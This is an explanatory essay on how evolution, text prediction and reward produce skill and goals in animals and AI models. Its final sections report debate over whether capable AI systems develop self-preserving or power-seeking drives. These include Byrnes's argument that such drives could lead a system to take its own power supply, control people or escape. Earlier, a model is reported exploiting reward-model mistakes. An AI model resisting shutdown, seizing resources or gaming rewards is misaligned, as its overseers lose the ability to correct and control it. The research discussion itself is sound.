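Suppose one agent in 1,000 carries a variant that leaves 5 per cent more offspring per generation than the others leave. The ratio of carriers to other agents then grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation:

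ratio after t generations = (1 ÷ 999) × 1.05ᵗ

After 200 generations, carriers outnumber non-carriers by about 17.3 to 1, so they make up about 94.5 per cent of the population.

| Generation | Carriers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 11.6% |
| 150 | 60.2% |
| 200 | 94.5% |

The variant becomes more common without any individual receiving a reward signal or learning anything. A carrier in the last generation may behave exactly like its ancestor in the first.

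A reinforcement-learning program could produce the same figures. If it chose among 1,000 equally likely actions and a reward multiplied the odds of one of them by 1.05 after each round, the chance of choosing that action would rise from 0.1 to 94.5 per cent in 200 rounds. The comparison with reward therefore works well if the whole population counts as the learner and each individual's life as one attempt.

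A game program that earns a reward becomes more likely to repeat what it did, but reproduction does not have this effect on an individual agent in Bejjani and colleagues' simulation. An agent that stumbles on a rich patch of food may have more children, but it is no more likely to make the same moves again, because its network does not change after birth.

Fitness also differs from reward in that nobody sets it directly. A programmer can reverse the reward in Pong without changing the game, but Bejjani and colleagues had to change the simulated world to change what evolution favoured. When they halved the damage an attack did, for example, agents evolved to attack less and spend more time foraging. Fitness becomes a reward signal only when someone writes a formula for it and sends the result to a learner. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats fitness as something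 that emerges from survival and reproduction, then constructs a reward to stand in for it. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) includes a reward of this kind, which gives an agent up to 1 point for each related genotype still alive, depending on how similar it is to the agent's own. If one relative's genotype matches completely and another's matches by half, the agent receives 1.5 points.

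Selection is also imprecise because it acts on whole lives, so a parent passes on its bad habits along with its good ones. Luck matters too. By a standard approximation, a single creature with a new 5 per cent advantage has only about a one in ten chance of founding a lasting line. A larger world produces more such creatures, which may partly explain why mining evolved there more reliably.

Skill can therefore develop without any individual receiving a reward, though in these simulations it still needed a process that kept or discarded variants according to their results. If that process counts as reward, the claim that skill needs reward also covers unlearned skills, such as a spider's ability to spin a web.

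### How evolution can produce a reward

Evolution is too slow to teach an animal where this year's food is, so the animal has to learn that. Learning by trial and error requires a way to tell good results from bad ones. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that this evaluation must be innate and evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates. Pain is an example, because many things that hurt an animal also reduce its chances of reproducing.

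Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, had already built creatures that worked this way. Each creature inherited two neural networks. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) explains that one network kept its inherited weights for life and used what the creature sensed to calculate a single number, which served as the reward. The other network chose actions and learned by trial and error to raise that number.

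Offspring inherited mutated copies of the weights their parent was born with, and nothing the parent had learned. A creature whose evaluation network gave high numbers near predators would learn to approach them, and would probably leave few offspring. Ackley and Littman did not have to specify which sights were good or bad, because selection removed the evaluation networks that led creatures to learn dangerous habits. Populations that could both learn and evolve generally lasted longer than populations that could do only one.

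Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward would be best for evolution to supply. They defined it as the one whose learners reach the highest average fitness across a range of environments. In one experiment, a Q-learning agent lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and the best was:

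| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A meal satisfied the agent for only one step, so it spent most of its life in the top row, where thirst reduced its reward by an extra 0.04 per step. Every reward that outperformed the best fitness-only reward penalized thirst. If the penalty was too large, agents avoided thirst but ate too rarely.

In another experiment, food escaped from a box unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the lid. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps. The best reward made a half-open box less unpleasant than the other states in which the agent was hungry. Agents therefore learned to open the empty boxes, and could eat as soon as food appeared. Tolman and Honzik's rats also learned a maze before it held any food. Evolution could have given them a similar reward for exploring, though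 this simulation cannot show that it did.

Singh and colleagues wrote the fitness function themselves and tested the rewards one by one, so their experiments show what selection could favour but do not simulate selection itself. The extra rewards help because the learner has limited time and knowledge. An agent that already knew that thirst prevents eating would drink without being rewarded for it. If the learner does not know this, evolution can make drinking rewarding in itself, and a means to fitness may then become a final goal for the animal.

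Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, let births and deaths do the searching. Their world held up to 450 prey and 50 predators. Each newborn had a random neural network and had to learn its behaviour from scratch, but it inherited four weights, w₁ to w₄, that determined its reward. Leaving out some fixed scaling factors, the reward was:

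reward = w₁ × food eaten + w₂ × effort + w₃ × closeness of prey + w₄ × closeness of predators

The weights started out random and close to zero, and nobody chose them after that. Animals that gathered enough energy were more likely to reproduce, and mutations changed the weights they passed on. After nearly 500 generations of prey, the weight for food had become strongly positive. Prey often evolved a negative weight for predators, which worked like fear. An animal can inherit this fear, though it could not learn it from being killed.

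In two of the five runs, however, most prey evolved a positive weight for predators. These prey also had a strongly positive weight for other prey, and Kanagawa and Doya suspect that staying in groups made individual fear less necessary. In another set of runs, the researchers replaced the predators with pits that took 10 units of energy from an animal. The weight for pits became positive in all five surviving populations, although a designer would almost certainly have made the pits a punishment. This was probably because animals attracted to the pits could reach food that more cautious ones left around them.

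In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025), experience also changes the inherited rewards. The creatures, called Ents, inherit from their mothers a weight for each component of the reward and an expectation of how much reward it will bring. When they become parents, they pass on these values as changed by their own experience. This is closer to cultural than to genetic inheritance, since genes do not record what a parent learned. The population gave up a harmful behaviour that was rewarding at first, did more of what helped it, and responded appropriately to new objects. Bailey still wrote the rule for updating the rewards, so the designer chose how rewards should change instead of what to reward.

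A species may also come to need reward less as it evolves. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that a species might begin by learning from reward and then keep any mutation that lets other useful information influence its learning. For example, birds that once learned about wasps only by being stung might evolve to learn from another bird's alarm call. Reward would first have helped establish what was worth learning.

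### What fits through the genome

Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. If two species reach the same adult ability, but one is born with 98 per cent of it and the other with 50 per cent, more of the first species' young will survive to breed. Learning is the better strategy when conditions change within a lifetime or when it leads to greater skill in the end.

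The genome cannot store a large brain connection by connection. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so the full list would need:

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, giving a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits. This is about 600,000 times too few to specify every connection in the human brain. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* could specify every connection, because its 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 connections would need fewer than 60,000 bits. For a large brain, the genome must supply rules for growing connections, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours". Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck* and suggests that it favours general rules that work for many tasks.

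These figures alone don't show whether the brain's detail comes mostly from the genome or from experience. The genome can specify only a little of that detail directly, so the rest may come from experience. But a short rule can also produce an elaborate network, and much of the network's detail may not matter for behaviour. Researchers have since compressed the weights of artificial networks by several orders of magnitude while keeping much of their skill, which supports Zador's view that a small genome could encode a lot of ability.

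His further claim, that a machine must be structured like a brain to match human abilities, has held up less well. In 2019 he wrote that artificial networks were far behind a four-year-old in language and reasoning. Language models, which lack a brain's innate circuits, have since far surpassed a four-year-old in both.

Other critics object to the word "innate" itself. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman, for example, thought that calling a behaviour innate discouraged people from asking how it develops. Ducklings prefer their own species' maternal call as soon as they hatch, but the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb found that this preference was no longer reliable in ducklings that had heard neither themselves nor their siblings in the egg. Ducklings inherit a way of developing the preference, and it depends on sounds that almost all of them hear. Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts* describes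 how arguments over instinct and learning reshaped the study of animal behaviour in the twentieth century, and defends the idea of instinct.

### Wiring with a history

Zador accepts that there is no sharp line between innate and learned behaviour. Rats have brain cells that become active when the animal is in a particular place, and these cells begin to form a map when a pup first explores outside the nest. The pup learns the map using an innate ability to make one. Tolman's rats likewise inherited the means to learn a maze that none of their ancestors had seen.

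Learning can also influence what becomes innate. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that animals able to learn a useful habit survive long enough for evolution to improve on it. Descendants born with more of the habit already in place spend less time learning it and make fewer mistakes, so over many generations selection may wire in what their ancestors had to learn. Researchers have used simulations and robots to test how learning and evolution interact, and *Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) reviews many of these studies.

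Evolution can also revise wiring designed by an engineer. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication in evolved e-puck robots* (2026), researchers set the strengths of a robot's reflexes by hand, then let evolution adjust them. The influence of obstacles on avoidance began at 0.9 and fell to between 0.53 and 0.79 in three runs, and the influence of hunger on exploration also fell in all three.

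Midler and Vazquez (2026) distinguish between evolution that prepares a network to learn and evolution that shapes all of its behaviour, with connections that stay fixed during life. Bejjani and colleagues' miners evolved in the second way. Like Walter's light-seeking tortoise, they cannot learn, but no engineer worked out how to make them go inland and return.

Whether a behaviour is learned or wired is therefore a sensible question about an individual animal's lifetime. An experimenter can remove a particular experience and see whether the behaviour still develops, as Gottlieb did with the ducklings. But the choice is a false one when explaining where skill comes from, because "wired" describes only what an individual starts with. A designer may have planned that wiring, or it may have survived thousands of generations in which other variants died out.

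## Language models trained to predict text

Robots that learn to fold shirts do so by predicting an operator's next movement, and language models learn from text in much the same way. The model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The document supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to mark the attempt. (Strictly speaking, the model predicts *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.) For a single word, the loss is:

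loss = −log p

Here p is the probability the model gave the word that came next, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the" and continues with "mat". If the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. Training adjusts the network to raise that probability, and if it reaches 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. A probability of 1 would bring the loss to 0, while a probability of 0.01 would make it 4.61.

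Engineers choose the network's design, the list of tokens and the training text. They do not build in grammar, geography or arithmetic, but a model needs each of these to predict some words well. If a text reads "17 × 24 =", a model that can multiply will give "408" a high probability, while one that can't has to spread the probability over many numbers. Like collecting pebbles in "Reward is enough", predicting text is a simple objective that can require many abilities if the world or the text is varied enough.

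### What base models can do

A base model has been trained only to predict text, so it continues a prompt instead of answering it. In an example from the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), a small base model, Ministral-3-8B, received the prompt "List three causes of World War I." It continued the prompt as if it were a post on a homework-help website, adding user names, ID numbers and posting times.

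A base model's output can make it look less able than it is. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 competition maths questions. Some models answered far more often when the question came inside a short text describing a conversation between a user and an assistant. Every model could solve some of the problems within eight attempts. On another set of 500 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69 per cent when given only the question, and none when an unfamiliar introduction came before it. As with Tolman's unrewarded rats, poor performance did not show that the knowledge was missing.

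Base models sometimes correct themselves, too. DeepSeek-V3-Base, a much larger model, interrupted one of its solutions with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a newer, smaller base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. In one attempt, it solved 71 per cent of the same 500 questions, but only 10 per cent of 120 harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school pupils. With 256 attempts at each AIME problem, it solved 62 per cent of them at least once.

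Reward may have influenced these models indirectly. Liu and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-Math's training text included material from chat models, and suspect that the model learned from questions and answers joined together. Developers usually train chat models partly by reward, so a base model can learn to imitate reward-trained systems without receiving a reward signal itself.

### Is the loss a reward in disguise?

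The loss is a number that depends on the model's output, and training uses it to change the model, so one could call a low loss a reward. The rules for changing the network do look alike:

prediction: change ∝ ∇ log p(next word in the text)

reinforcement learning: change ∝ A × ∇ log p(the model's own attempt)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and ∇ is the direction of adjustment to the network that most quickly increases the quantity after it. A is the *advantage*, which is positive if the attempt earned more reward than usual and negative if it earned less. The prediction rule always raises the log-probability of an output taken from the data, while the reinforcement learning rule raises or lowers the log-probability of the system's own attempt, depending on its consequences.

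Prediction becomes reinforcement learning if the model picks a word at random according to its own probabilities and receives a reward of 1 when the word matches the text. If the right word had a probability of 0.25, the model would pick it one time in four, and the average change to the model would be a quarter as large as in prediction. For a word with a probability of 0.001, it would be a thousandth as large. Turing's child, who has to guess a poem one word at a time, faces the same problem. Prediction avoids it because the model is given the right word.

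Training a model to predict text also preserves the variety in the text, while rewarding it for matching the text favours a single best answer. Suppose that in the training text, "The coin came up" is followed by "heads" 60 per cent of the time and "tails" 40 per cent. A model that gets one point for each match does best by always choosing "heads", which averages 0.6 points. Choosing in proportion to the text would average 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model trained on prediction has its lowest average loss, 0.67, when its probabilities are exactly 60 and 40 per cent. Raising "heads" to 90 per cent increases the average loss to 0.98, because "tails" then has a probability of only 10 per cent and the loss is large each time it appears.

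For goals, the most important difference is that the model's predictions don't affect the training text. The next sentence stays the same whatever probability the model gives "mat". Sutton argued to Patel that predicting the next token is not a goal because the predictor doesn't influence the tokens. The neurons playing Pong could make their input more predictable by hitting the ball. If engineers scored a language model on how well it predicted its own writing, it might make that writing more predictable by keeping it dull and repetitive, but ordinary prediction training doesn't give it that opportunity.

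An observer can describe a base model as maximising the negative of its loss, but, as with the light-seeking robot, that does not make the loss a reward signal. The model does not learn by trying actions and adjusting to their results.

### Whose goals are in the text?

People in stories, emails and court records pursue goals, so a model that predicts such text has to write about goals convincingly. Suppose a base model receives the opening of a thriller in which a burglar has to open a safe before the guard returns. It might write that she enters the combination, finds that someone has changed it, and gets out a drill, in which case she passes the blocked-route test within the story.

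A language model writing about a thief trying to open a safe need not share her goal, just as Shakespeare could write about Romeo pursuing Juliet without wanting her himself. In the next paragraph, the model may write just as resourcefully about the guard who is trying to catch her. If someone adds the sentence "The police were waiting outside", the model is likely to continue with her arrest and trial rather than find another way for her to open the safe.

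The opposing view is that a model needs goal-seeking machinery to predict goal-seekers well. To predict the moves in a grandmaster's recorded chess game, a model has to work out which moves are good. To predict how an expert repairs a computer, it has to represent what is wrong with the computer and which actions might help. The better it predicts such people, the more it must share their ability to find means to an end.

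That machinery can also have effects outside the text. Suppose an engineer connects a base model to a computer that carries out any command the model writes, and begins the text with "The technician had to get the server running again". If the first repair fails, the error message becomes part of the text, and the model predicts what a determined technician would try next. The server may end up working because the system found another way when the first one failed, whether the goal belongs to the model or to the technician in the text.

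Both views can be right, because the ability to reach a goal is separate from the choice of goal, as it was in the maze rats. In a base model, the opening text can set the goal, as hunger or thirst did for the rats. To test whether the model has a goal of its own, an experimenter could have it write as a technician, a saboteur and a bored clerk, and check whether it favours some outcome in all three roles. If it repairs a server as the technician and breaks it equally well as the saboteur, the goal came from the text. An outcome that persisted across many such roles would be evidence of a stable preference.

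In practice, a base model is unreliable. It may drift into another kind of document or repeat itself, and about 12 per cent of Qwen3-4B-Base's attempts at AIME maths problems contained no final answer. Developers use post-training to make the model consistently play one character, a helpful assistant. The training text already contains similar characters, including the AI systems of science fiction.

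### What reward adds

Post-training often begins with more text prediction, using example answers written for the purpose. Reward usually comes afterwards. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and its score becomes the reward. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks the answer, and the result determines the reward.

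The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped the example answers when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it released in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how they started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and repeated four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question, each with its reasoning.
2. A program compares the final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, runs the code on test cases. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does putting the reasoning between the required markers.
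3. Each answer receives an advantage: A = (its reward − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward, excluding the reward for layout, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. The advantage does not show which step of a wrong answer was the mistake.

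The team gave the model no worked solutions during this training. It made about 5.3 million attempts, in 10,400 rounds of 512 answers each. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human contestant's. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 per cent. The test has since become too easy for leading models, but the result showed how much a simple check on the final answer could improve a base model.

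During training, the model wrote longer answers and more often stopped to reconsider, once writing "Wait, wait. Wait." in the middle of a solution. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that reward alone had led the model to develop new reasoning strategies.

Liu and colleagues found that the base model already corrected itself before it received any reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so more often, but answers in which it reconsidered were not necessarily more accurate. Some of the extra length of its answers may come from the training formula, which in the version they examined divides each answer's effect by its length. Each word of a 2,000-word wrong answer then gets half the penalty of a word in a 1,000-word wrong answer, so long failures are harder to unlearn. When they removed the division, wrong answers stopped growing and accuracy held up.

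The method also depends on a reliable checker. For general requests, DeepSeek's later model R1 received rewards from networks that had learned to judge answers. The team used these rewards only in the last 400 rounds of training, because when they were used for longer, the model began to exploit the networks' mistakes.

### New ability or more reliable ability

A model's score can rise because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually fail if it gets only one, but its chance of succeeding at least once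 in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99 per cent.

The models trained by RLVR did better when given a single attempt at each problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them in maths, programming and problems involving pictures. In one training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Like the model rewarded for saying "heads", the trained models had concentrated on answers that usually worked and lost some of the rarer ones that worked on other problems.

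Yue and colleagues read one base model's solutions to the hardest primary-school problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems, so lucky guesses do not explain the base models' success. They also found that the base model already gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two AIME problems. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning stayed within the limits of their base models.

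*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion, calling the improvement "a genuine enhancement" rather than a reordering of existing answers. Yue and colleagues used trained models from that project, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as an improvement.

One reply is that the training was too short. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model at the chip company NVIDIA for about 16,000 GPU-hours. Its scores rose by 14.7 points in maths, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the required format. The report doesn't compare the original and trained models over many attempts, so it can't show whether the longer training taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) separates format from reasoning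 and finds a modest real gain. After 2,000 further rounds, accuracy rose from 30 to 41 per cent even under lenient marking. But in another test, the base model, given 64 attempts, could solve all 29 problems that RLVR had apparently fixed.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer the best explanation of why the results conflict. They trained small models entirely on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The training text contained problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic steps, and they counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. On problems of that length, RLVR made the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but no more likely to succeed at least once in 128 attempts. When they rewarded the model on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which it could occasionally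 solve, it also solved more problems of 11 to 20 steps within 128 attempts.

RLVR therefore added ability at the edge of what the model could already do. Most of the maths and programming problems in Yue and colleagues' tests were probably within what base models could already do, because their training text includes so much about both subjects. RLVR also needed a starting point from training on prediction. It did not help the models transfer their reasoning to a new kind of story when such stories made up 0.1 per cent or less of the training text, but it worked well when they made up 1 per cent.

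The advantage formula explains why a model learns nothing from problems beyond the edge of its ability. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, avoided this by first training the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near its limit, and then applying RLVR. After three rounds, their models solved 9.8 percentage points more problems within 256 attempts than the base models did, while models trained with ordinary RLVR solved about half a point fewer. The models first learned the new methods by predicting the teacher's text, and reward then made their use of those methods reliable.

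Researchers still disagree about whether reward can teach a model to combine skills. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it can, by improving the simple steps that make up longer solutions. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right 30 per cent of the time, it will succeed about 6 times in a million. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it will succeed 35 per cent of the time. In practice this is a new ability, even though the model could already do each step some of the time. *Select and Improve* (2026), however, found that models that had seen examples of two linked problems learned through reward to solve chains of three to five, while models that had practised only the separate problems did not improve on chains at all. The second result conflicts with earlier work by Yuan and others.

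Zhang, Lu and colleagues looked at which words RLVR changes. They let Qwen3-4B-Base write the answers, but wherever its first choice of next word differed from that of its RLVR-trained version, they used the trained model's choice. This replaced only about 4 per cent of the words, yet it recovered about 90 per cent of the improvement on a single attempt. The percentages of AIME problems solved in a larger run were:

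| Attempts allowed | Base model | After RLVR | Base model with borrowed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The trained model often began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin that way recovered 35 per cent of the gain. The trained model also wrote "Wait" far more often than the base model did, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed points lowered its score on one attempt from 10 to 4.5 per cent. Reconsidering helps only at the right moment, and reward seems to have improved the model's timing. Borrowing the trained model's choices also preserved more of the base model's variety, so what reward teaches can be gained without all the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed.

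### How much today's agents owe to each

These experiments mostly used small models and maths problems. Developers train the agents of 2026 with far more reward, on tasks that can involve hundreds of actions. The companies publish little about that training, so any estimate of how much prediction and reward each contribute is partly a guess. The evidence suggests that an agent gets most of its knowledge, and most of the individual steps it can take, from learning to predict text, and that it learns which step to take next and becomes dependable through reward.

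Reliability matters much more for an agent than for a model answering one question. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and cannot repair its mistakes, will finish a 50-step task about once in 200 tries. At 99 per cent, it will finish about 60 per cent of the time. Users can't always make up for unreliability by running the agent 256 times, because someone would have to recognise the successful attempt, and an email sent by mistake during a failed one can't be unsent. Just making existing ability reliable can therefore turn an impractical agent into a useful one.

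The present method could not have produced these agents by applying reward to an untrained network. Choosing at random from 100,000 tokens, such a network would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts on average. Every advantage would be 0 in any practical amount of training time, so the network would have nothing to learn from. AlphaZero could start from random play because every game ended in a result, and one side won whenever the other lost.

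Whether reward also gives a model new instrumental goals is a separate question. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) found that signs of such goals in one model rose early in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and later fell below their starting level.

A model can learn a skill by predicting text from another model that learned the skill with the help of reward. DeepSeek trained a small Qwen model to predict solutions written by R1, and Yue and colleagues found that it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. The small model received no reward in that training, but part of its skill came from the rewards R1 had received, much as a spider's ability to build a web comes from selection among its ancestors.

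## The argument over whether intelligence brings its own goals

Language models get most of their knowledge from prediction and much of their reliability from reward. Researchers disagree on the separate question of whether a far more capable system would also pursue outcomes that nobody gave it. Some think it would not, because goals have to come from evolution or a designer. Others think that training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it pursue outcomes, and that nearly any outcome gives it a reason to keep running and acquire resources.

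### Instincts that machines never needed

In the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neural network researcher Yann LeCun and Zador, who proposed the genomic bottleneck, argued that people expect machines to seek power because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in our primate ancestors, whose intelligence helped them gain status and leave more offspring. But intelligence, like horns, can help an animal dominate others without making it want to. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live largely alone and the females do not seek dominance. Evolution wired the goal of survival into even the simplest organisms, but AI systems never went through natural selection and can serve whatever goals people set.

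The comparison between species is good evidence that an animal can be intelligent without seeking dominance. It is weaker evidence about whether a machine would resist shutdown for some other reason, such as having a job to finish. Similarly, a courier doesn't need an instinct about vans to lock one, because having parcels to deliver is reason enough to prevent its theft.

In *The Resource Frame* (2025), first published as *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Eric Drexler compares what evolution and machine learning select. An animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no further copies of its genes, so all animal abilities evolved in bodies that had to maintain themselves. In machine learning, training keeps the network settings that reduce the loss, and engineers keep the designs and training methods that produce useful systems. Neither kind of selection depends on whether a particular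 system continued to exist. Drexler thinks the closest parallel is the breeding of domestic animals. Dairy cattle give far more milk than their wild ancestors did, but they need people to look after them.

On this view, the usual result is *responsive agency*, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or role. It may be unclear what such a system would preserve. Many AI products combine dozens of models that start up for one job and then stop. If a fleet of robots shares what each one learns, the knowledge can outlast any individual robot.

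Drexler accepts that developers can produce goal-seeking or self-preserving systems through particular choices, such as using reinforcement learning in an environment or training a model on text by people who value survival and power. But he claims that such behaviour does not come with intelligence by default. He does not think this makes AI safe. He worries more about systems that become extremely good at pleasing people, as social media feeds did, and damage their judgement in the process.

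The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), blames part of the disagreement on the word "goal", which covers both the drives of evolved creatures and the narrow, context-dependent targets of programmed systems. Evolved drives stay the same across situations and include a deep impulse towards self-preservation. He makes a similar point about deception. A moth does not know that its markings deceive predators, but its genes spread if they do. Nothing comparable depends on whether a language model misleads a user, so Boudry calls the model's behaviour only the appearance of deception. He does think that natural selection could eventually give AI systems selfish drives if they copied themselves in the wild, and he supports a ban on releasing agents that can do so.

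Boudry's distinction is real, but the blocked-route test requires much less than an evolved drive. The simulated mouse that learned to go to the top right-hand corner had no stake in its own survival, yet it reached the corner in mazes it had never encountered. A system that can pursue a narrow target that persistently might not let someone stop it, even if it has no survival instinct.

### LeCun's design for built-in drives

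In 2019, LeCun said that until someone had the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI, people in this debate were "arguing about the sex of angels" (quoted in The Next Web, *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots*, 2019). Three years later, he proposed a design himself. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a system with drives written in by an engineer and other abilities that are mostly learned.

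A perception module estimates the state of the world, and an actor proposes sequences of actions. A *world model* predicts what each sequence would lead to. The cost module then gives every predicted state s a single number, C(s), which measures the system's "discomfort":

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the *intrinsic cost*, which engineers write and learning cannot change. TC is the *critic*, a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Two further modules store recent states and prepare the other modules for the current task.

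The intrinsic cost is itself a weighted sum, with one term for each drive:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

In a robot, one term might act like pain, rising when a force overloads the joints, and another like hunger, rising when the battery runs low. LeCun also suggests terms for curiosity, the company of people, and finding people's pain unpleasant.

Suppose a robot with a low battery has a parcel to deliver. It considers two plans, and the world model predicts three steps of each:

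| Plan | Battery cost at each step | Parcel cost at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver first | 2, 4, 8 | 3, 0, 0 | 17 |
| Recharge first | 2, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 8 |

The robot takes the first action of the plan with the lower total, observes the result and plans again. It goes to the charger although nobody programmed the trip, whereas Walter had to design the circuit that was supposed to bring his tortoises home. The robot's choice depends on the weights as well as the terms. If the parcel term counted five times as much, the totals would be 29 and 32, and the robot would deliver the parcel first.

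With the critic, the robot doesn't have to simulate everything. The critic learns to predict later costs from earlier states, by reducing its squared error on stored pairs of the two. If it predicted a cost of 3 for a robot far from its charger with a low battery, and the cost later reached 8, training raises the prediction, so the robot starts avoiding that situation before the battery runs down. LeCun compares this anticipation to fear. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) adds that changes in the critic could represent the influence of culture, norms and other people, while the basic drives stay the same. The robot can also turn its plans into habits by training a faster network to imitate the planner's choices, much as AlphaZero's network learned to predict the results of its own search.

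LeCun says intrinsic objectives drive the behaviour of such a system, instead of "hard-wired programs, external supervision, or external rewards". The cost is still a number that scores how well things are going, so its negative could serve as a reward signal. Ackley and Littman's simulated creatures also each had a fixed part that calculated their reward, though evolution set that part rather than an engineer. The main difference from trial and error is that LeCun's robot can calculate which actions would lower the cost before it tries any of them.

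Reward would teach this robot little about the world. In slides for a colloquium, LeCun (2022) estimated that a system gets "a few bits for some samples" from reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 bits from each labelled example, and millions of bits from each video sample when it has to predict the next frames. Turing had objected to reward on similar grounds. LeCun's design therefore gets its knowledge mainly from prediction, and its final goals are wired in.

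LeCun expects this arrangement to keep machines under control. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", unlike language models, which developers make safe by further training. The cost module could also penalise breaking fixed rules, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he predicts that AI will work like a staff of research assistants who may be cleverer than the scientists they work for, but that "we will still be their boss".

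### What should the fixed part contain?

Steven Byrnes objects in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost, and that some of the suggested drives could turn the system against its owners. A robot that avoids hunger has a reason to take control of its own power supply if it realises that people might not recharge it. A robot that avoids pain has a reason to control anyone who might hurt it, and a curious robot has a reason to escape from people who give it nothing interesting to do.

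An engineer could leave those drives out, but Byrnes doubts this would be enough. Curiosity may be necessary for the system to learn at all, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell also gives a system reasons to seek control. Treating the machine well would not reliably solve the problem either, because people who return kindness have drives besides hunger, pain and curiosity, and somebody would have to build similar ones into the machine.

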